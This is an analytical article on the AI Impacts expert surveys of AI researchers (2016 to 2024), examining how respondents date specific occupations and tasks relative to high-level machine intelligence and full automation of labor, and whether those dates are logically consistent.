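# Specific Tasks and Occupations That AI Researchers Date Later Than Human-Level AI on Everything

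## The surveys and how they ask for dates

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, and its collaborators ran the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. They asked people who publish AI research when machines would be able to do various things. Some questions were about a single task, such as folding laundry, or a single job, such as surgery. Others were about when machines would be able to do everything that people do for a living.

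*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the results of the first edition. Respondents gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers within 45 years. They gave much later dates for the automation of one job, AI researcher. The even chance came after 80 years among respondents who had taken their first degree in Europe, 109 years among those who had taken it in Asia and about 124 years among those who had taken it in North America. An AI researcher's work consists of tasks, so if machines can do every task better by 2061, they can do all of the AI researcher's tasks better by then, and nothing remains that could take until the 2090s or later.

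Such answers recur in the later editions. How much they reflect AI researchers' beliefs, rather than the effects of the questionnaire, depends a good deal on how the survey works.

### Four editions

Katja Grace of AI Impacts has led every edition, and the recruiting has changed little. The team lists the researchers who published at leading AI venues in the previous year and writes to every address it can find. In 2016 and 2022 the venues were two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS (called NIPS in 2016) and ICML. In 2023 the team added three more conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal (JMLR), and the number of respondents nearly quadrupled. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the journal article on the second and third editions, compares the 2023 respondents from the two original conferences with the full sample and finds very similar opinions. The added venues therefore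 probably do not explain why dates moved between 2022 and 2023.

| Edition | Fielded | Venues | Respondents | Response rate | Results published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 3 May to 28 June 2016 | 2 | 352 | 21% | 2017; journal version 2018 |
| 2022 | 12 June to 3 August 2022 | 2 | 738 | 17% | 2022; journal version October 2025 |
| 2023 | 5 to 24 October 2023 | 6 | 2,778 | 15% | January 2024; journal version October 2025 |
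| 2024 | December 2024 | 6 | 2,052 (1,580 analysed) | 10% | September 2026 |

The last row comes from press coverage, mainly Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business news site, so it deserves a little more caution than the others. Portfolio reports that the team wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies and kept 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake. A Czech article, SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, gives the same month and rough response rate. According to Portfolio, the team suspects that the sample includes too few researchers from the frontier AI companies, because those companies publish less and less at the six venues. The answers were about 21 months old when they were published.

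Response rates were 10 to 21%, so the people who replied may differ from those who didn't. The team tries to reduce this bias by paying respondents and keeping the invitation vague. In 2023 the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". The team also tested the questions on people who thought aloud as they answered. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the method, which Grace wrote in October 2025, an average of 96% of those who saw an ordinary question in the 2023 survey answered it. The most skipped question, which 90% answered, was about the number of years until machines could take over the job of AI researcher.

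These respondents know the technology, but few of them are forecasters. In 2023, only 7.6% said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive. Many of the others probably came up with their dates while answering the survey.

### What the questions ask

Two of the survey's questions cover everything at once. One asks about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which the survey defines as achieved when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The survey tells respondents to ignore aspects of a task "for which being a human is intrinsically advantageous", such as being accepted as a juror, and to "Think feasibility, not adoption".

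The survey defines full automation of labor (FAOL) in two steps. An occupation is fully automatable when "unaided machines can accomplish it better and more cheaply than human workers", with the same exception for jurors and the same reminder about feasibility. FAOL is reached when this is true of all occupations, so that whichever one you pick, machines "could be built to carry out the task" to a higher standard and at a lower cost than people can. HLMI and FAOL are the survey's general milestones, as opposed to single tasks or occupations. Neither milestone requires that anyone has bought such a machine or lost a job to it.

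No respondent dates both HLMI and FAOL. The questionnaire randomly assigns people to questions at each stage, which in 2023 produced 1,714 forecasts for HLMI and 774 for FAOL. Respondents assigned to HLMI date it immediately and are told to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". Those assigned to FAOL get no such instruction and first date the full automation of four occupations: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. They then name an existing occupation that they expect to be among the last to be fully automated, and date that too. They date FAOL last, just after thinking about this occupation. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) sorted the write-in occupations in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the preprint of the journal article, and found that computer and mathematical jobs formed the largest group, with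 91 mentions.

Each respondent also estimates when a few individual tasks will become feasible. In 2023, each person was given four tasks from a list of 39, so each task received around 250 estimates. The 2016 list had 32 tasks, and the sample was much smaller, so one task received only 24 estimates. An individual task counts as "feasible" when one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it in under a year if it chose to.

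Different people date HLMI and the individual jobs, so a later date for a job doesn't show that any one person contradicted themselves. But the surveys assign these questions at random, so the two groups should hold similar opinions, and with groups as large as those of 2023, a gap of decades is very unlikely to be due to chance. The same people date both the jobs and FAOL. Everyone who dates HLMI also dates some individual tasks, but only a few of the many on the list.

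### From three answers to one year

Respondents give three answers to each question about timing, which is framed in one of two ways. In the fixed-probabilities framing, they give the number of years until the event has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having happened. In the fixed-years framing, they give the chance that the event will happen within set periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years (10, 25 and 50 in 2016). Half of the respondents get one framing and half get the other, and each person keeps the same one throughout.

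In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the fixed-years framing gave systematically later dates than the fixed-probabilities framing, although a perfectly consistent forecaster would describe the same curve in both. For HLMI in 2023, respondents gave an even chance after 17 years in the fixed-probabilities framing and after 34 in the fixed-years framing. Grace and colleagues wrote in the preprint that they do not know whether either framing is more accurate, and they give the two equal weight.

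The team then has three points per person, each a number of years paired with a probability. Through these it fits a gamma curve, which starts at zero, climbs and flattens out towards 100%. Two numbers fix such a curve, one for its shape and one for how far it stretches along the time axis. Two numbers cannot in general satisfy three points, so some misfit remains. In the 2016 analysis Grace and colleagues used least squares, which means choosing the curve F for which this sum is smallest:

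(F(t₁) − p₁)² + (F(t₂) − p₂)² + (F(t₃) − p₃)²

Here F(t) is the height of the curve after t years, and p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the respondent's three probabilities.

To pool the answers, the team averages the curves and not the dates. For every future year it takes the height of each person's curve and computes the mean across all N respondents:

pooled F(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + F_N(t)) / N

The year in which this pooled forecast crosses 50% is the date that people usually quote.

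The date when the pooled forecast reaches 50% can differ widely from the mean of the respondents' own 50% dates. In an invented example, three respondents' curves reach 50% after 10, 30 and 200 years, and each curve is exponential, the simplest kind of gamma curve. The mean of the three dates is 80 years, but the pooled forecast reaches 50% after about 31. If the third respondent changes the 200 years to 2,000, the mean rises to 680, while the pooled date moves only to about 36. A few people with extremely late dates therefore cannot move the pooled date into the far future by themselves.

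Averaging also spreads the forecast out. For FAOL in 2016 the median answers were 50 years for a 10% chance, 100 years for 50% and 200 for 90%. The pooled forecast reached 10% after only 20 years, and 50% after 122. A minority with early curves is enough to lift the average to 10% long before the typical respondent gets there. (The medians come from people who answered in years, the pooled forecast from both framings, so some of the difference may lie there.)

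A gamma curve always reaches 100% eventually, so it cannot represent the view that an event may never happen. It also never falls, so it cannot fit the answers of a respondent who gives a 40% chance within 10 years and a 30% chance within 20. Analysts must either exclude such answers before fitting or replace them with a rising curve that the respondent did not describe.

The half of respondents who are asked for probabilities at fixed years usually give none for anything more than 50 years away. When the pooled date for FAOL is 93 years ahead, as it was in 2023, their contribution to it comes from extending the fitted curve past their last answer. A small change in the probability they give for year 50 can then shift the 50% year by decades.

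### The dates for the general milestones

| Edition | HLMI, 50% year | FAOL, 50% year | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

Two of these figures differ between sources. The 2022 date for HLMI was first published as 2059 and became 2060 after small changes to the code and data cleaning, though Portfolio still has the older number. The 2016 date for FAOL is 2138 if calculated from the 122 years in the body of the 2017 paper, but the 2025 journal article has 2136, which matches the rounded 120 years in the 2017 abstract. Both differences are small compared with the gap itself. The 2022 row is less certain than the 2023 row because it is based on about a quarter as many respondents.

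The gap between the forecast dates for HLMI and FAOL shrank from 104 years in 2022 to 56 in 2024. But both milestones also came much closer, and the gap grew relative to the time remaining. FAOL was 2.7 times as far away as HLMI in 2016 (122 years against 45) and 4.1 times as far in 2024 (74 years against 18).

The pooled forecasts for HLMI and FAOL are about a decade apart at 10% probability and about 70 years apart at 50%. In 2016 the pooled forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance within 9 years and FAOL a 10% chance within 20. In 2023 the 10% years were 2027 for HLMI and 2037 for FAOL.

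The survey also offers a third way to estimate a general date, without mentioning HLMI or FAOL. Respondents estimate how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI has covered since they began working in it, and the team extrapolates from that pace. In 2023 the median projection reached human level in 19 years, much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for FAOL. However, each projection covers only one area and ignores any acceleration.

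Grace and colleagues call the gap surprising in the journal article, because reaching HLMI would seem to imply FAOL or come close to it, and they say they do not know what causes the gap. According to Portfolio, the 2024 edition gives no clearer explanation, though it allows that the differing definitions and ways of asking may contribute.

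## What the general milestones imply about single tasks and jobs

If event A cannot happen without event B, then B is at least as likely as A at every date. Let A be HLMI, and let B be the point when machines can install the electrical wiring in a new home, one of the tasks on the 2023 list. The 2023 respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047. In every future where HLMI arrives by then, machines can also wire a home by then. They can do it in some other futures too, where different tasks still defeat them, so the total chance for wiring is:

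P(wiring by 2047) = P(HLMI by 2047) + P(wiring but not HLMI by 2047) ≥ 50%

Machines that do every task better than people can also wire a home, so wiring a home must be at least as likely as HLMI. A person who gives HLMI 50% and wiring 40% has committed what psychologists call the conjunction fallacy.

The same reasoning works for any other year, so the chance that AI can do wiring by a given year is never lower than the chance of HLMI by that year. Since the chance of HLMI reaches 50% in 2047, the chance for wiring must reach 50% in 2047 or earlier.

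That is only the minimum, and a coherent forecast would usually be well above it. HLMI requires machines to master every task, and each extra requirement lowers the odds. If ten tasks each had a 90% chance by 2047 and were independent, the chance of all ten would be only 35%. Real tasks are far from independent, since one advance often helps with many of them, so the true chance would be between 35% and 90%. Still, someone who puts HLMI at 50% by 2047 should put most single tasks well above that. Giving wiring exactly 50% makes sense only for someone who is sure that if machines can wire a home by 2047, they can also do everything else by then.

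### Pooling keeps the order

AI researchers disagree a great deal about dates, but disagreement alone cannot put two pooled forecasts in the wrong order. Suppose three people give HLMI a 20%, 40% and 90% chance by 2047, and give wiring 30%, 40% and 95%. Each of them obeys the rule, and so do their averages, which are 50% for HLMI and 55% for wiring. In general, if every respondent's curve for B is at least as high as their curve for A in year t, then

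(B₁(t) + B₂(t) + … + B_N(t)) / N ≥ (A₁(t) + A₂(t) + … + A_N(t)) / N

because each term on the left is at least as large as the matching term on the right. The result doesn't depend on taking the mean. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the 2023 answers for AI Impacts and preferred the median of the curves, which keeps the order as well.

If the same people date both events and their pooled forecasts come out in the wrong order, some of them broke the rule. Even if the pooled forecasts come out in the right order, a minority may have contradicted themselves.

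### Telling a violation from an accident

For jobs and FAOL, the sample size hardly matters, because the same respondents date both. If each respondent is coherent, the pooled forecasts will be in the right order whether there are five respondents or 774. The order could be wrong only because some people skip a question, so the two groups don't match perfectly.

HLMI is different, because another random group dates the jobs, and only a fraction of the respondents date any one task. Chance can put more optimists in one group than in the other. To see how much this matters, take the average probability that each group gives for some year. The standard error of the difference between the two averages, which measures how far chance typically moves it, is

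√(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people in the groups, and s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of their answers. Probabilities lie between 0 and 100%, so s can be at most about 50 points. Even in that worst case, two standard errors come to about 4 points for a job in 2023, 7 points for a task in 2023, and 21 points for the 2016 task that had only 24 answers. Chance rarely produces a bigger difference than that. A 2016 task therefore has to trail HLMI by a lot before it counts as a violation, while a job in 2023 does not.

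Comparing the probabilities two forecasts give for the same year is safer than comparing the years in which they reach 50%. When Adamczewski reran the original method on the 2023 data, the pooled forecast for HLMI reached 20% in 2031, 50% in 2047 and 80% in 2110. For FAOL, the pooled forecast reached those levels in 2051, 2110 and 2843. (The published midpoint for FAOL is 2116.) Between 2110 and 2843, the FAOL forecast takes about 24 years, on average, to rise one percentage point, so a small error can move the date it reaches a given probability by decades.

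Grace and colleagues also show how noisy the dates are. They compared the 50% answers from 2022 and 2023, using a test that discards the most extreme values, and gave a confidence interval for each shift. The interval ran from 1 to 6 years earlier for retail salesperson, from 9 to 35 years earlier for AI researcher and from 13 to 62 years earlier for FAOL. For proving publishable theorems it ran from 7 years later to 7 years earlier. Much of this width comes from the smaller 2022 sample, so the 2023 dates alone are less noisy. Even so, a task's lag of two or three years behind HLMI in one edition is little evidence of a real difference, unlike a job's lag of decades in every edition.

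Question framing can also skew the results from small groups, because the fixed-years framing yields later dates. If 24 people date a task, 15 could easily get one framing and nine the other, which would shift the pooled date even if nobody's opinion changed.

The fitted curves could also cross by accident, even when both sets of answers are coherent, because they rarely match all three of a respondent's answers. Adamczewski found that the worst fits among the fixed-probabilities answers match two of the points and miss the third, which is always the 10% or the 90% answer. One respondent gave an event a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve put it at 99.98%. When Adamczewski used curves that pass through all three answers exactly, however, the pooled forecasts barely changed. Poor fits can therefore distort one person's forecast, but they probably don't reverse the order of two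 pooled forecasts that are far apart.

The questionnaire also has a mistake in its fixed-years framing, where the longest period is 50 years for jobs and tasks but 40 for HLMI. Grace and colleagues explain that the mistake dates from an earlier edition and that they kept it so the editions would stay comparable. As a result, they fit the HLMI curves to a different third point from all the other curves.

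The raw answers for 10 and 20 years avoid both the fitting and the mistake. According to Adamczewski, the mean chance in 2023 was:

| Within | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 18.3% | 6.0% |
| 20 years | 34.7% | 12.3% |

The difference at 20 years is 22 percentage points. If half of each group had the fixed-years framing, chance could explain at most about 6 of those. The mistake about the third point doesn't explain the difference either, because respondents gave HLMI a 54.6% chance within 40 years and FAOL only 24.7% even within 50. So people did answer the two questions differently, but whether they also broke the rule depends on what HLMI implies.

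### Which implications hold

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the project page for the third edition, describes almost all of its questions as identical to those of 2016 and 2022, so the questionnaire in AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) can serve as the source for the exact wording in all three.

| General milestone | Specific milestone | Does the general one imply it? |
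|---|---|---|
| FAOL | Any occupation | Yes, by definition |
| HLMI | A task that people already do for a living | Yes, with a few exceptions |
| HLMI | A whole occupation | Only if a job is no more than its tasks |
| HLMI | Beating the best Go players after a human number of games | Only if learning from so few games is itself one of the tasks |
| HLMI | Solving a Millennium Prize problem | No |

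FAOL implies that each occupation is fully automatable, with almost no room for interpretation. Both questions use the term "fully automatable", and however a respondent defines an occupation, "all occupations" includes AI researcher and the occupation that the respondent expects to be among the last to be automated.

HLMI's definition covers "every task", so reaching it implies that machines can do the tasks human workers already do. Mathematicians prove theorems that top journals publish, for example, and electricians wire houses. Much of the respondents' own work is also on the 2023 list, as the task of taking a research question in machine learning, running a study and writing a paper that a leading conference could accept. HLMI is also harder to reach than any of these tasks because it requires machines to be cheaper than people, and the tasks do not.

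Respondents could date a few tasks later than HLMI without contradicting themselves. When dating HLMI, they ignore any advantage that comes simply from being human, but the questions about single tasks don't exclude such advantages. One of these tasks is to provide phone banking without annoying customers more than human operators do. If customers dislike talking to machines as such, HLMI could arrive before machines could do that task.

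These implications depend on the word "every". Grace and colleagues based their definition on an earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, in which HLMI meant a machine that could carry out *most* human professions as well as a typical human. That milestone implies nothing about any particular profession, so a person could expect it in 2047 and expect machines to replace AI researchers in 2150 without contradiction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, attributes this older definition to the ESPAI when it describes the gap between HLMI and FAOL. If respondents had actually seen that definition, a large gap would hardly be surprising.

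### Is a job more than its tasks?

Inferring from HLMI that a whole occupation can be automated requires assuming that the job consists only of tasks. *high level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*, a LessWrong forum post by someone who worked at AI Impacts during the 2022 and 2023 surveys, reports that Grace meant "task" broadly enough that a whole occupation would count as one complicated task. On that reading, HLMI includes FAOL and should, if anything, come later. The questionnaire's wording also supports this reading. Its definition of FAOL refers to machines that could be built to carry out "the task" for any occupation, and AI Impacts filed the FAOL questions under the heading "HLMI via jobs".

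But the post also describes a reading on which the implication fails. A respondent might think of a task as narrow and well specified, and of a job as including responsibilities too vague to count as tasks. For example, the machine-learning study on the task list begins with a research question supplied by someone else, while an AI researcher also has to decide which question is worth a year's work and when to give up on it. A machine might beat people at every well-specified task and still be poor at working out which tasks to do.

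Choosing a research question is also something people do for pay, so it arguably belongs to "every task" as well. Taken literally, the definition seems to include both this and the handing over of work between machines. But respondents may have had something narrower in mind, and Grace and colleagues themselves call the relationship between tasks and occupations debatable. An occupation dated after HLMI is therefore weaker evidence of a contradiction than one dated after FAOL.

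### Tasks that HLMI need not include

The 2023 list includes one task that goes beyond what human workers can do. The machine receives a list of long-standing unsolved problems in mathematics, such as the Millennium Prize problems, and has to solve one without further human help. There are seven Millennium Prize problems, each with a million-dollar prize, and six were still open when the 2023 survey went out.

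HLMI requires machines to do better than human workers. A mathematician asked to solve a problem on this list would almost certainly fail, so a machine that failed slightly less often and cost less would already be the better worker. The LessWrong post credits Dávid Matolcsi with the related point that nobody knows whether humans can solve these problems at all. A respondent can therefore expect HLMI in 2047 and a solution to such a problem years later without breaking the rule.

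One would still expect a solution to follow HLMI at some point, since mathematicians do occasionally solve long-standing problems, and machines that outperformed all of them at lower cost could presumably put in far more work. How soon depends on how hard the problems are, and experts disagree about that. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that in a 2025 survey, a quarter of the experts put the chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040 at about 81%, and another quarter put it at only 30%.

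Other tasks limit how the machine may learn. One is to defeat the best Go players after training on only as many games as those players have played. According to the questionnaire, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo had probably played a hundred million games against itself, 2,000 times the 50,000 that the champion Lee Sedol had probably played in his life. HLMI requires machines to play Go better and more cheaply than people, however many games they train on. So a late date for this task doesn't conflict with an earlier date for HLMI.

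Someone could object that learning quickly is also part of people's work. A new employee picks up a job from a few weeks of examples, and in many jobs no larger supply of examples exists. This is a good objection for some of the tasks, such as translating a newly discovered language as well as a team of human experts would, using a single document that exists in both languages. HLMI implies that task, because the shortage of data is part of the experts' problem, and a machine that needed a thousand such documents couldn't do their work. HLMI probably requires machines to learn from little data wherever data are scarce, but it doesn't require them to do so in Go, where the limit is artificial because a machine can always play more games against itself.

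Limits on equipment work in much the same way. One task requires a two-legged robot to beat the fastest human runners over 5 kilometres through city streets. A machine on wheels could outdo human workers at running errands and delivering parcels, so HLMI can arrive before a two-legged robot wins the race. Professional runners race for a living, but being human is arguably the whole point of that job, and the definition of HLMI disregards advantages that come from being human.

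### Two differences in wording

Only the HLMI question tells respondents to assume that science continues undisrupted, which in principle loosens the rule. Suppose a respondent sees a 20% chance that a catastrophe halts AI research before 2047, and a 50% chance of HLMI by then if no catastrophe happens. Their probability that a job becomes automatable by 2047 then only has to be at least 40% (80% of 50%). An answer of 45% for that job would be coherent, even though it would appear to violate the rule by being below 50%.

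The catastrophe can justify a large gap only if forecasters think it very likely. In the raw 2023 answers, FAOL had a 6.0% chance within 10 years, about a third of the 18.3% for HLMI. If HLMI implies FAOL, a single forecaster with those averages would be coherent only if they saw about a two in three chance of a disruption that stops automation within 10 years. The LessWrong post says it is hard to know what disruption respondents could have been expecting, given that COVID did not delay AI by decades. Its writer also doubts that most people read the question closely enough for the instruction to matter. The instruction also can't explain why a job is dated after FAOL, because it appears in neither question.

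The questionnaire also counts a single task as "feasible" once a top laboratory could do it within a year, whereas it asks when HLMI will exist. If machines that do every task already exist, every task is feasible, but a task can become feasible before anyone has built a machine for it. Taken literally, this difference should make the predicted dates for tasks earlier than those for HLMI.

A single task could consistently be dated later than HLMI only if respondents took "Think feasibility, not adoption" to mean that HLMI arrives once machines *could* be built, however long the building takes. FAOL is worded in this looser way. A robot electrician that would take three more years to build might then count towards the general milestone, but the single task would not count as feasible until less than one year of work remained. This would justify dating a task a few years after the general milestone,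 but not decades after it.

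## Occupations dated later than all tasks or all jobs

Respondents first date four named jobs and one "last" job of their own choice, then FAOL. The AI Impacts (2022) questionnaire shows the four named jobs in a grid, with three boxes to fill in for each. It describes them as "present-day occupations", so respondents don't have to guess what jobs people will hold in 2100.

Dating an occupation's automation later than full automation of labor (FAOL) is inconsistent, because FAOL includes every occupation. Dating it later than high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which covers all tasks, is inconsistent only if an occupation is no more than its tasks. In the published averages, the occupations that lag by several decades all do so relative to HLMI, not FAOL.

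### The pooled dates

| Milestone | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 2027 | between 2027 and about 2040 | after 2027, but earlier than in 2022 | – |
| Retail salesperson | 2031 | between 2031 and about 2040 | after 2031, but earlier than in 2022 | – |
| Surgeon | 2053 | after 2053 | after 2053, but earlier than in 2022 | – |
| AI researcher | about 2110 (estimate) | earlier than in 2016 | 13 to 48 years earlier than in 2022 | – |
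| Respondent's own "last" job | 2116 (median, not pooled) | – | – | – |
| HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 | 2042 |
| FAOL | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 | 2098 |

The 2016 forecasts for truck driver, retail salesperson and surgeon come from the 2017 paper. For 2022 and 2023, Grace and colleagues plot these three jobs and AI researcher on a chart in the journal article and describe in words how the dates moved. The three jobs got later dates in both years than in 2016, while AI researcher got earlier ones. All four dates came closer between 2022 and 2023. Truck driver and retail salesperson appear on the chart's near-term scale, where the last labelled year is 2035, so both dates must fall before about 2040. The column for the 2024 edition lists no jobs because press coverage of that edition concentrates on HLMI and FAOL.

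In the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, researchers did not date the automation of truck drivers or retail salespeople later than high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Even a date of 2040 for either occupation would be seven years earlier than the HLMI date in the 2023 survey.

AI researcher was a large violation in 2016, with a pooled date of probably about 2110, some 50 years after HLMI and nearly 30 before FAOL. This date is an estimate because Grace and colleagues plot the pooled date on a timeline in the 2017 paper but print figures only for three regions, which are 80, 109 and 123.6 years ahead. Weighted by each region's share of the respondents, these average 104 years. Averaging only approximates pooling, and for milestones whose pooled date is printed, it overestimates the number of years by 3% for truck driver, 6% for surgeon, 7% for retail salesperson and 9% for FAOL. Correcting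 the 104 years for a similar error gives 95 to 101. The regional table also omits about 17% of the respondents, who could shift the result somewhat.

The date for AI researcher very probably came after the date for HLMI in 2022 and 2023 too. The journal article's chart ranks the milestones by how far their dates moved between those two editions, and AI researcher comes between FAOL, which moved 48 years, and HLMI, which moved 13. To match HLMI by 2023, AI researcher would have had to move from about 2110 in the 2016 edition to 2047, a shift of about 63 years. At most 48 of those years could have come between 2022 and 2023, so at least 15 would have had to come between 2016 and 2022. In that period HLMI moved by only one year, and FAOL and the other three jobs all moved later. Because AI researcher moved further than HLMI between 2022 and 2023, if it was still dated later than HLMI in 2023,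 the gap must have been larger in 2022.

### How surgeon became a violation

In 2016, researchers dated surgeon to 2053, eight years before HLMI, as it should be. By 2023, they had moved HLMI from 2061 to 2047 and surgeon to some year after 2053, a violation of more than six years. Surgeon would have come after HLMI even if its date had stayed at 2053.

In 2022 the forecast for HLMI was 2060, and the forecast for surgeon could have been earlier or later. The chart shows that the surgeon forecast then moved less than the HLMI forecast, so between 2022 and 2023 surgeon either went from slightly earlier than HLMI to later, or was already later and the gap grew. In 2024 the HLMI forecast moved earlier again, to 2042. The surgeon forecast would have had to be at least 11 years earlier than in 2023 to fall no later than HLMI.

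HolonIQ's *How likely are different occupations to be fully automated* (2023), an analytics firm's short summary of the 2022 results, puts the chance of full automation within 50 years at 90% for truck drivers and 80% for retail salespeople. It also reports that half of surgeries and surgeon roles may be automated, which looks like a misreading of a 50% chance that machines could do the whole job. If these figures are medians, they fit the journal article's description. The 2016 medians, also for 50 years ahead, were 95%, 91.5% and 50%, so respondents in 2022 gave slightly lower chances for driving and retail, and gave surgeons the same chance by 2072 that respondents in 2016 had given by 2066. But this is a weak source, and it can't settle the order in 2022, because people who answer in probabilities also give later dates for HLMI.

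A six-year lag would be weak evidence by itself. On Adamczewski's figures, the pooled probability of HLMI rises by roughly half a percentage point to two points a year around 2047, so a six-year lag would correspond to a difference of between 3 and 11 points. Chance can produce a difference of about 4 points between groups of this size, and the instruction to assume undisrupted science could explain a few more. But the true lag may be longer, and even a tie would be odd, since HLMI requires so much more than surgery.

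### The 2016 answers before any curves

AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), the project page for the first edition, also lists the median answers, which don't require curve fitting. The first three columns of numbers show how many years it will take for the chance to reach a given level, according to respondents who answered in years. The last three show the chance within a given period, according to respondents who answered in probabilities.

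| Milestone | 10% | 50% | 90% | In 10 years | In 20 years | In 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50% | 75% | 95% |
| Retail salesperson | 5 | 13.5 | 20 | 30% | 60% | 91.5% |
| Surgeon | 10 | 30 | 50 | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| AI researcher | 25 | 50 | 100 | 0% | 1% | 10% |
| Own "last" job | 50 | 100 | 200 | 0% | 0% | 3.5% |
| FAOL | 50 | 90 | 200 | 0% | 0.01% | 3% |
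| HLMI | 15 | 40 | 100 | 1% | 10% | 30% (in 40 years) |

AI researcher is dated later than HLMI in both halves of the table, but by very different amounts. People who answered in years dated it 10 years later at both a 10% and a 50% chance, and gave the two milestones the same date at 90%. People who answered in probabilities gave HLMI a 10% chance within 20 years and AI researcher a 1% chance. They gave HLMI a 30% chance within 40 years, but AI researcher only a 10% chance even within 50.

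The violation exists without any curve fitting, but its size in the pooled forecast depends heavily on the fitting. Among respondents who gave probabilities, the median one gave AI researcher a 10% chance at year 50, so the year when that person's chance reaches 50% comes only from extending the curve. The lag of about 50 years is therefore much less certain than the finding that respondents date the job later than HLMI.

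The 2016 medians for surgeon are also consistent with the pooled forecast. Surgeon comes before HLMI in all three columns of years and has a higher chance than HLMI at 10 and 20 years.

The job that respondents chose themselves had the longest lag. Its median was 100 years, compared with 40 for HLMI. Respondents picked this job because they expected it to be automated late, so the late date is unsurprising. But if a job is only a set of tasks, HLMI covers every job, including the last to be automated. The respondents who dated HLMI presumably also had some idea of which work would be hardest for machines, but the questionnaire didn't ask them to name it first.

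The 2016 survey collected 259 responses on HLMI and 97 on FAOL, split between two ways of asking, so each job's median summarises the answers of around 50 people. Despite these small samples, the 10-year lag in one half of the table is harder to dismiss because the other half, which comes from different people, shows the same order and a much wider gap.

### Where respondents studied

The 2017 paper groups the 2016 job dates by the region where respondents took their first degree. The numbers are years from 2016 until a 50% chance.

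| Milestone | Europe | North America | Asia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 13.2 | 10.6 | 10.2 |
| Retail salesperson | 18.8 | 20.2 | 10.0 |
| Surgeon | 46.4 | 41.0 | 31.4 |
| AI researcher | 80.0 | 123.6 | 109.0 |
| HLMI | 45 to 50 (estimate) | 74 | 30 |
| FAOL | 130.8 | 168.6 | 104.2 |

Grace and colleagues state the HLMI dates for Asia and North America in the text. The European estimate comes from their regression, in which Europeans' HLMI dates were about 1.7 times as far away as those of respondents from Asia, other things being equal. The same regression puts North Americans' dates 2.9 times as far away as those of respondents from Asia, but the pooled dates differ by a factor of 2.5, so the European figure is probably a little under 50 years.

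Respondents in all three regions dated the automation of AI researchers' work decades later than HLMI. The lag is about 30 years in Europe, 50 in North America and 79 in Asia, where respondents expect HLMI soonest. They dated HLMI 44 years earlier than North Americans did, but dated the automation of their own job only 15 years earlier.

Respondents in Asia also dated surgeon later than HLMI, at 31.4 years against 30, but chance could explain the gap. Asia supplied about 30% of the respondents, so roughly 30 people answered about the jobs and 80 about HLMI. Chance could separate groups of that size by as much as 20 percentage points in the worst case, and a lag of 1.4 years corresponds to far less.

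In the Asian figures, AI researcher is dated 4.8 years after FAOL, even though FAOL includes that job. In Europe the job is dated 51 years before FAOL, and in North America 45 years before. The small size of the Asian group doesn't by itself explain this result, because the same people answered both questions.

But a skipped question could explain this order. One person among 30 contributes up to 3.3 percentage points to the pooled forecast. In the full 2016 sample, the pooled FAOL forecast took 102 years to climb from 10% to 50%, or about 0.4 points a year. If the Asian forecast was about as steep, the 4.8-year gap corresponds to about 2 points, so a single respondent who dated FAOL but skipped AI researcher could have reversed the order. Curves that fit a few people's answers badly could also have reversed it.

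The safest reading is that the two dates are nearly tied. That is still surprising, because FAOL also requires machines to be able to do every other job. To hold these dates coherently, the group would have to be almost certain that hardly any other job will take much longer once machines can do AI research. Thirty people are too few to show that researchers educated in Asia generally believe this. Region of study is also a rough label, because many of these respondents now study or work outside Asia, as Grace and colleagues point out.

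### The last job against all jobs

The most direct test of the strict rule uses the job that the respondent expects to be automated last. The FAOL date can't be earlier than the date for this job. It could reasonably be a little later, because the respondent may be wrong about which job will be last.

Among respondents who answered in years, AI Impacts gives a median of 100 years for the last job and 90 for full automation of labor (FAOL). If everyone had answered both questions coherently, the last job could not have the higher median. However, the 2017 paper reports the FAOL median as 100 years, which would make the two medians equal. The discrepancy between the two sources' FAOL figures is about as large as the gap between the last-job and FAOL medians that AI Impacts gives.

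Such medians can jump when people answer in round numbers. Most of the published medians for distant events are 50, 100 or 200, which suggests that many people chose those values. If the two middle answers for FAOL were 80 and 100, the median would be 90, and one more or one fewer respondent could make it 100. The people who answered in probabilities put the two events in the right order at 50 years, with 3.5% for the last job and 3% for FAOL, but at 20 years they put FAOL ahead by 0.01 percentage points.

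The 2016 averages therefore don't show that respondents commonly dated the last job later than all jobs. Respondents gave the two events nearly the same date, as they should if they were thinking of the last job. They also put the named jobs in the right order. The median for AI researcher was 50 years, well before either figure for FAOL. AI researcher probably still came before FAOL in the 2022 and 2023 editions, because its pooled date was about 2110 in 2016 and earlier in those editions, while the earliest date for FAOL in them was 2116.

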